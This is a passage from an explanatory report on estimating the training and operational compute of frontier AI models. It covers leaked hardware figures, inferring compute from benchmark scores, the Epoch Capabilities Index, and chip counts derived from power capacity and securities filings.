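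Transformer reports that, according to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and normal utilization, that gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ corresponds to about 33 percent utilization over 95 days.

Other estimates depend on the one for GPT-4. The start-up Inflection stated that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for the newer model to match. If Inflection-2.5 used that much and the 40 percent figure was accurate, GPT-4 must have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI did not raise its GPT-4 estimate, and the difference is small enough to ignore, but an error in one leaked number can spread in this way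 to estimates for other companies' models.

Chip-hours can be estimated from a developer's remarks about cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million would pay for 15 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP because both the training cost and the hourly price are uncertain.

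The two kinds of evidence give conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, which drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges at 40 percent utilization gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the benchmark figure. Even the smallest cluster and shortest run at 30 percent utilization give 9 × 10²⁵, which is still higher. The hardware estimate is probably better because it rests on evidence about this particular run rather than on how well other models performed.

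### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three labels. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. These are 90 percent intervals, so a "Confident" estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP means there is about a 90 percent chance that the true value is between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵.

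An entry is rated "Confident" when the developer reported the value directly, or when the only assumption is a utilization between 30 and 50 percent. More ambiguity, such as MedBERT's unstated number format, can lower the rating to "Likely". GPT-4 is the methods page's example of "Speculative", because the number of chips and the length of the run come from secondhand reports. The arithmetic adds less than a factor of two of uncertainty, and the rest of the error margin allows for the possibility that the reports are wrong.

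The labels are coarse. Read literally, the one on GPT-4 allows up to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken 25,000 A100s about eight years. Each label also covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. If a model's compute is well known but its dataset is not, the label understates how certain the compute figure is.

In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses different labels (high-precision, low-precision and speculative) and classifies GPT-4 as low-precision. The examples below vary in the quality of their evidence.

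| Model | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Published parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision |
| Grok 3 | Company statements, training time and hardware | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision |
| GPT-4 | Estimated hardware and duration | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Remarks about cost | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
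| Claude Opus 4 | Comparison with other estimated models | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Performance and Google's resources | None | Speculative |

Nine of the 33 models in the list have a high-precision label, and none of these comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models have no compute figure, but Epoch AI includes them because their performance and their developers' resources suggest a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

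### GPT-5 and the unknown share of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's earlier GPT generations each used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. The article gives no compute figure for GPT-5 and compares only the final training runs.

The argument is mostly about OpenAI's incentives. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to scale up reinforcement learning so that tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining. It also cost far less, because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of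 the pretraining. In its example, OpenAI could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training at $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have needed more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead of OpenAI in coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead took a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as it could before release.

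The main unknown is how much compute that post-training used. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed it was between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the underlying model. The share may have risen fast after that, since Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that was 1 percent of pretraining compute in September 2024 would have equalled it by May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out.

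GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even counting reinforcement learning. Suppose GPT-5's pretraining took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. To match the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, reinforcement learning would have had to use about four times as much compute as pretraining, which seems unlikely. But if GPT-4.5 was near the bottom of its range, reinforcement learning could have closed the gap with less compute than pretraining used. Any single estimate for GPT-5 would be much less certain than this ranking.

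Neither method works well for reinforcement learning, where chip-hours and operations can give very different estimates of the amount of training, as they did for Olmo 3. Developers of closed models publish neither figure.

### Reused models, distillation and synthetic data

Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what to include in a model's training compute. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its V3 model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model because they share a pretraining run. Anyone adding up compute across a database has to do the same or count V3's pretraining twice. With closed models, outsiders often cannot tell whether a new release came from a new pretraining run or from further training of an existing model. The difference can change the estimate of new compute by a factor of ten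 or more.

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, makes it harder to draw a boundary around a model's training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, against 2.664 million for pretraining. Post-training could be this short partly because V3 learned to reason from a model in the R1 series, which had already undergone compute-intensive training. The 5,000 GPU-hours presumably exclude that model's training.

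The same question arises when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training should count. If DeepSeek-V3 generated a trillion tokens for a smaller model, this would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, at 2 operations per active parameter per token. V3's own pretraining took more than 40 times that. Counting only the data generation therefore adds little to the smaller model's total, while counting V3's pretraining as well could make it several times larger.

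A developer can settle whether a larger model was used in training with a single statement, but few have been as specific as Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved a larger or more expensive model in any way.

### Frontier models of 2026

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Developers have since brought larger clusters online but have published little that would let outsiders estimate the compute used in training runs on them.

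Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes no 2026 models and omits GPT-5 and Grok 4. Epoch AI names another 22 models that might be above that threshold. It does not seem to have published a count of 2026 frontier models that lack a compute estimate. For comparison, it had compute values for 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. The share is almost certainly lower for the leading closed models of 2026.

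Company announcements can be misleading. OpenAI and Nvidia both described GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, as "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip. An analyst who took this to mean a 90-day pretraining run at 40 percent utilization would estimate roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be a record. But SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says that only the reinforcement learning ran on that cluster and that pretraining never reached that scale. Chips have much lower utilization during reinforcement learning, so the same hardware running for the same number of days could perform several times fewer operations.

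Independent forecasters have guessed the training compute of the largest 2026 models, and one puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and possibly GPT-5.5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forecaster starts with the memory of the machines that probably run the model, which limits the model to around 10 trillion parameters, then assumes that an eighth of them are active for each token and that the developer used about the ideal amount of data for a model of that size. The estimate uses the counting method, but every input is a guess. It also conflicts with what Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025, which was that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP was likely until 2027. The RAND question, which closes in June 2027, is whether any developer will have reached 10²⁷ by then. Unless a developer publishes its figure, the answer will depend on estimates like these.

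## Inferring training compute from benchmark scores

A developer can keep a model's size and hardware secret, but once it sells access to the model, anyone can test it. When Epoch AI lacks the inputs for either of its main methods, it sometimes estimates training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as answering science questions or writing code. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a missing value with an estimate based on known values.

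The method depends on the fact that benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute. Within a family of models that share a design and similar data, this relationship is regular enough to predict scores in advance. The relationship is weaker across developers because differences in design, data and training also affect scores. Epoch AI has to rely on this weaker relationship because the developers whose compute it wants to estimate rarely document their recent models.

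### From a score to a compute figure

Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute and benchmark scores it knows, such as Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to score against the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat at the bottom, where every model fails, and at the top, where every model gets nearly everything right. To estimate a closed model's compute, Epoch AI finds the model's score on the curve and reads off the corresponding compute. It checks that the estimates stay reasonable when it leaves out some of the scores, and combines them with other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

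Here is an invented example. Suppose that scores on some test follow this curve, where C is training compute in FLOP:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀ C − 24.5)))

The midpoint is 10^24.5, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at which a model scores 50 percent. The slope is 1.5 per factor of ten. Solving for compute gives:

log₁₀ C = 24.5 + ln(score / (1 − score)) / 1.5

If a closed model scores 82 percent, the second term is 1.52 / 1.5, or about 1.01. The estimate is therefore 10^25.51, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

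| Score in the invented example | Implied compute (FLOP) | Increase in the estimate from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| 82% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 11% |
| 90% | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 20% |
| 97% | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 89% |

Near a benchmark's ceiling, moving from 97 to 98 percent nearly doubles the compute estimate, and the wording of the prompt alone can change a score by one point. The ceiling can also be well below 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43 percent for the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model could properly earn at most 57 percent on those tiers, so a raw score of 50 percent was already close to the ceiling.

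Real curves can be flatter than the invented one, so the same difference in score produces a larger error in the compute estimate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. At that rate, the estimate is about three times too high for a model that scores 6 points better than its compute would predict, and ten times too high for one that scores 12 points better. The slope is steeper on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, at 17 points, but the scores there are much more scattered. Using many benchmarks averages out some of the scatter, but doesn't correct errors that shift all of a model's scores in the same direction.

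### The 11 imputed models

Epoch AI used this method when it compared how fast training compute was growing for language models from China and from elsewhere, with data from January 2025. It had no compute figures for some of the most important models, so it imputed figures for 11 models from benchmark scores, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept these figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its other estimates.

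In the comparison, compute for the largest Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold a year for the largest models from elsewhere. Adding the 11 estimates did not noticeably change this result, which is good evidence that the comparison was sound but does little to show that the estimates were right. The non-Chinese trend covered 60 models released since 2018, and growth of 4.8-fold a year over that period multiplies compute by tens of thousands, so several recent points could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the trend much.

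In a rough check on one model, GPT-4.5, the benchmark-based compute estimate is about a quarter of the middle hardware-based estimate. Most of the known problems with the method would make an estimate too high, so a low one is a little surprising. One possible cause is that the models on the curve had inflated scores. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks. Since these models supply much of the known compute data, a closed model with less inflated scores would appear to have used less compute than it did.

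### Why equal scores can hide unequal compute

Suppose a developer finds a training method that gets the same result with a third of the compute, and uses it to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model scores 82 percent, whereas older methods would have given 69 percent. An analyst using a curve fitted to older models would estimate 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the true figure. More benchmarks would not help, because the better method raises all the scores together.

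Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used models roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. This leaves fewer points to fit, and the method still requires a guess at the closed model's efficiency, which is nearly the same as guessing its compute.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves also vary widely. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall by as much as 60-fold a year. A commenter thought this was an overestimate but that threefold was too low. Even at threefold, a curve fitted to models a year older would give an estimate of training compute three times too high.

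Adjusting for a model's age would not reliably fix the problem either. According to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. The comment adds that Gopher's paper described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference.

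The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides more cases. In the version Epoch AI used in September 2026, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 129. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two may be equally capable, but Llama used roughly ten times as much training compute. Anyone who assumed from the similar scores that the two models used similar compute would have overestimated DeepSeek-V3's by about that factor.

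Reinforcement learning can raise a score substantially without a new pretraining run. DeepSeek-R1 scored 140, nearly 7 points above V3, the model it builds on. Some of the gain comes from test-time computation, since reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This computation happens during deployment rather than training. Its effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which largely teaches the model to use the extra steps well.

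OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 scored 138, yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute. An analyst who inferred compute from a single curve of score against compute would have concluded that GPT-5 used more.

Distillation from a larger model can give a small model a much higher score than its own training compute would predict. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained partly on synthetic text, scored 131, slightly above Llama 3.1 405B. To use as much training compute as Llama, Phi-4 would have needed about 450 trillion tokens, many times more than any developer has reported.

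A benchmark is contaminated when its test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. If contamination raised the model's score in the invented example from 82 to 90 percent, the compute estimate would nearly triple. Outsiders seldom know enough about the training data to correct for this.

### The shrinking supply of known models

Fitting a curve requires models with known compute, preferably including some about as capable as the model being estimated. Such models have become scarce at the frontier. Epoch AI left many of the best performers, such as OpenAI's o1, out of its GPQA and MATH trends because it had no compute estimates for them. Some of the compute values it did use were partly guesses. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, Epoch AI estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a reported 10 trillion tokens and an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters.

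Documented models that are much weaker than the newest ones are of little use, because few tests give informative scores for both. Grok 3, one of the largest models with a fairly good compute estimate, scored 139 on the capabilities index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174. On a benchmark where Grok 3 would get half the questions right, Fable 5.2 would probably score close to the ceiling.

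Newer open-weight models can fill part of this gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 and an August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155, and most developers of open models publish enough information to calculate pretraining compute. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data probably contribute much more to performance now than they did in 2024, so pretraining compute alone predicts scores less accurately.

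### Circularity

An imputed compute figure contains no new evidence about how compute affects performance. In the invented example, the analyst assumed the model lay on the curve and chose the compute that put it there. If someone later added the model to a chart of scores against compute, it would fit the curve perfectly, and enough imputed models would make the relationship look far tighter than it is.

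Imputed compute values would also distort studies of algorithmic progress. The model that actually used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be recorded at 3.2 × 10²⁵, making it look exactly as efficient as the older models, so researchers would miss its efficiency gain.

Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude imputed values from any analysis of compute and benchmark performance. Its database records the method behind each compute estimate, so users can filter out the imputed ones. Researchers can still use these values for questions that do not involve capability, such as roughly how large the biggest training runs were in a given year, though the errors can also distort trend lines in that work.

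### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to measure capability alone. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this because, according to Epoch AI, models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuing public version of that scale.

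The index borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability rather than its compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the one used for imputation, but nobody knows any model's horizontal position beforehand. The fitting procedure finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Scores for two models on the same benchmark are evidence about which model is more capable, and scores for one model on two benchmarks are evidence about which benchmark is harder. Chains of these overlaps connect GPT-4 to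 models released three years later.

The slope determines how finely a benchmark distinguishes between models. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points on WeirdML.

Epoch AI sets the index's scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, with at least four benchmark scores for each model. If a model has several thinking-time settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark, deliberately including the benefit of test-time computation.

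### The Bayesian revision and recent scores

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, November 4, 2026) changed how the index handles uncertainty. The old version produced one best fit and estimated its uncertainty by refitting to resampled data. The Bayesian version starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and calculates how probable each combination is given the scores. Each model's published figure is the average of its resulting distribution, with a range that has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

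Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72 percent probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The new statistical model cannot use a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI records it as 99.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this choice affects the results. It could, because small differences between scores near 100 percent imply large differences in capability. On ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99 percent corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 percent to 33 points. The choice matters less when a model has many mid-range scores on other benchmarks,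 because those give a more precise estimate of its capability. In a toy model from the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives a model's capability to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95 percent only to within 4.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, its score of 174 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI had found that the top score was rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending the trend in the top score gives about 168 for early November, so Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of what the trend would predict. An earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Scores can change whenever Epoch AI adds data or changes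 its method, so small differences between figures published at different times mean little.

A single number also hides differences between skills. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, found four dimensions in the benchmark data: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to act as an agent, and performance on older question-answering tests. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that the size of an index point depends on modeling assumptions, much as with IQ. By this argument, the index supports claims that one model is better than another more easily than claims that progress has doubled in speed.

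Good benchmark scores also may not predict how well a model does useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Where capability scores can replace compute

For the many people who have used training compute as a rough stand-in for capability, the index is often a better measure. It can show which models lead and how the gap between developers is changing, even if they publish nothing about training. It would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, whereas compute probably would not have. Because Epoch AI calculates the index without assuming anything about compute, researchers can also compare the scores with known compute figures without the circular reasoning that imputation involves.

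The index cannot show whether a model crossed a legal threshold set in FLOP, what the training run cost or how much electricity it used. It also cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, since both raise the score. A forecaster who wants to predict the effect of ten times more compute still needs compute figures for the models on the chart. A developer can report its planned compute before training starts, but outsiders can calculate an index score only after they have access to the finished model.

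## Estimating the compute used for research and deployment

The methods described so far estimate the compute used to train a single model, but large developers use most of their compute for research and deployment. They report this compute even less often than they report the compute for training runs. A training run produces a model, and the model's technical report is an obvious place to state the compute used. Failed experiments have no such report, and deployment is ongoing, so there is no natural point at which to total its compute.

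Counting operations is not practical either. An outsider would need the model size and token count for thousands of unpublished experiments, and the number of tokens each model processes every day. Analysts therefore estimate how many chips the whole company uses and try to split that total by purpose.

### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group made such estimates for five developers in September 2026. The group counts the chips, owned or rented, that each developer can use for research, training and deployment. It excludes chips that a parent company rents to others.

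Electrical power is the best starting point for estimating compute. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports.

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent probability that OpenAI's figure refers to IT power, as data center operators' figures usually do. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other losses. If OpenAI instead meant the power of the whole facility, the IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After allowing for this, for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, Epoch AI arrives at a middle estimate of 1,950 megawatts for the end of 2025.

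Epoch AI next estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000 watts each, so H100s account for 60 percent of the power sold. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, 60 megawatts would power 40,000 H100s and the other 40 would power 40,000 A100s.

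Finally, Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,453 watts, so a megawatt supports 688 of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. A megawatt of GB200s therefore provides as much computing power as about 1,210 H100s, or 76 percent more than a megawatt of H100s.

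For OpenAI, the calculation gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing power grew about 17-fold because the newer chips were more efficient. If the early power capacity figures of 0.2 and 0.6 are both rounded to the nearest tenth, capacity could have grown anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold in 2024.

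Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against press reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the rate of spending at the end of 2025 by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. The intervals overlap, but the spending estimate is about a third higher, which is a reasonable indication of how much two sensible methods can differ.

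H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but the number of users a company can serve also depends on how quickly its chips move data to and from memory. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

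### Five developers at the end of 2025

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
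| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

Epoch AI published these figures at launch. The documentation gives a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so global chip sales are little help in estimating how much any one of them used.

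Google DeepMind's interval is wide mainly because Google has not published how much of its computing power the lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were up and running. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud. But the cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, and the other half includes advertising and other systems unrelated to DeepMind's work on leading models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest:

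0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

That share of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million. The interval for DeepMind's overall share runs from 32 to 67 percent, so the estimate could vary about twofold even if Google published an exact count of its working chips. It is also unclear whether "half" referred to power, money or computing speed. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40 percent of Google's total capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the 50-50 split, because it would leave little capacity for Gemini's consumer products and Google's other systems.

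The interval for Meta is even wider relative to the estimate, for the same reason. Meta also uses AI chips to run the algorithms that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI estimates that the AI lab's share of Meta's working chips is between 33 and 80 percent.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the comparison looked, Epoch AI used a wider range than for OpenAI's own figure. It also had to guess the share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing power per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's chips, but raising that share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent. The conflict with financial data is more serious. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025,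 but the memo put its capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also cover slightly different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the computing power. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models under a different arrangement, and OpenAI's power figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft used. Epoch AI estimates that those chips might add up to 25 percent to OpenAI's total. The earlier analysis allowed for up to 50 percent.

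### Disclosure compelled by securities law

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to disclose its finances, including large costs and commitments that it might prefer to keep private. It does so in a Form S-1 filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. The SEC does not vouch for the filing, but investors can sue over false statements in it, so its figures are better evidence than press leaks or a competitor's memo.

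Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). About $5.6 billion of that fell in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter, for which the investment research firm Sacra gives an expense of $9.863 billion. That quarter's expense was 58 percent of revenue (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026).

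Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The analysis presumably draws on the same filing, so it does not independently confirm the figure. It adds that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

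Spending can grow faster than compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's expense.

Press accounts of Anthropic's future commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion from the original filing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately lists $125.2 billion of rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic and up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX. Adding both to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which may explain most of the gap between the two accounts. Nolan reports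 $895.4 billion from the first amendment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $900.9 billion from a later amendment.

Nearly all of the $900.9 billion is for compute and supporting infrastructure, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. About half of the total extends beyond 2030, when Anthropic will presumably be using chips that do not exist yet. Some contracts also require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The total therefore cannot be converted into a number of chips and would be a poor forecast of how much compute Anthropic will use.

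Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) object in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic left out how much it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Those details would help outsiders work out which chips Anthropic uses and at what price, two of the things Epoch AI had to guess.

### Prices and customers in other companies' filings

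A supplier's disclosures can fill some of the gaps in a customer's. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, rents out part of its data centers near Memphis. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the price would be roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. Large buyers were paying $1.30 to $1.60 an hour on three-year contracts in August 2025. An analyst who divided Google's payments by the older prices would overestimate the number of chips about threefold.

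Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and an unspecified part of Colossus 2. At the price Google pays, $1.25 billion would rent about 380,000 H100-equivalents, so around 100,000 of them would be in Colossus 2. Anthropic may have negotiated a different price.

Accounting categories can hide how much a company spends on cloud computing. In its S-1, filed in May 2026, SpaceX combined cloud computing with infrastructure and gave only the combined increase for 2025, about $1.8 billion. It also reported xAI and the social network X as one segment. Epoch AI could establish only that xAI's cloud spending was probably $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

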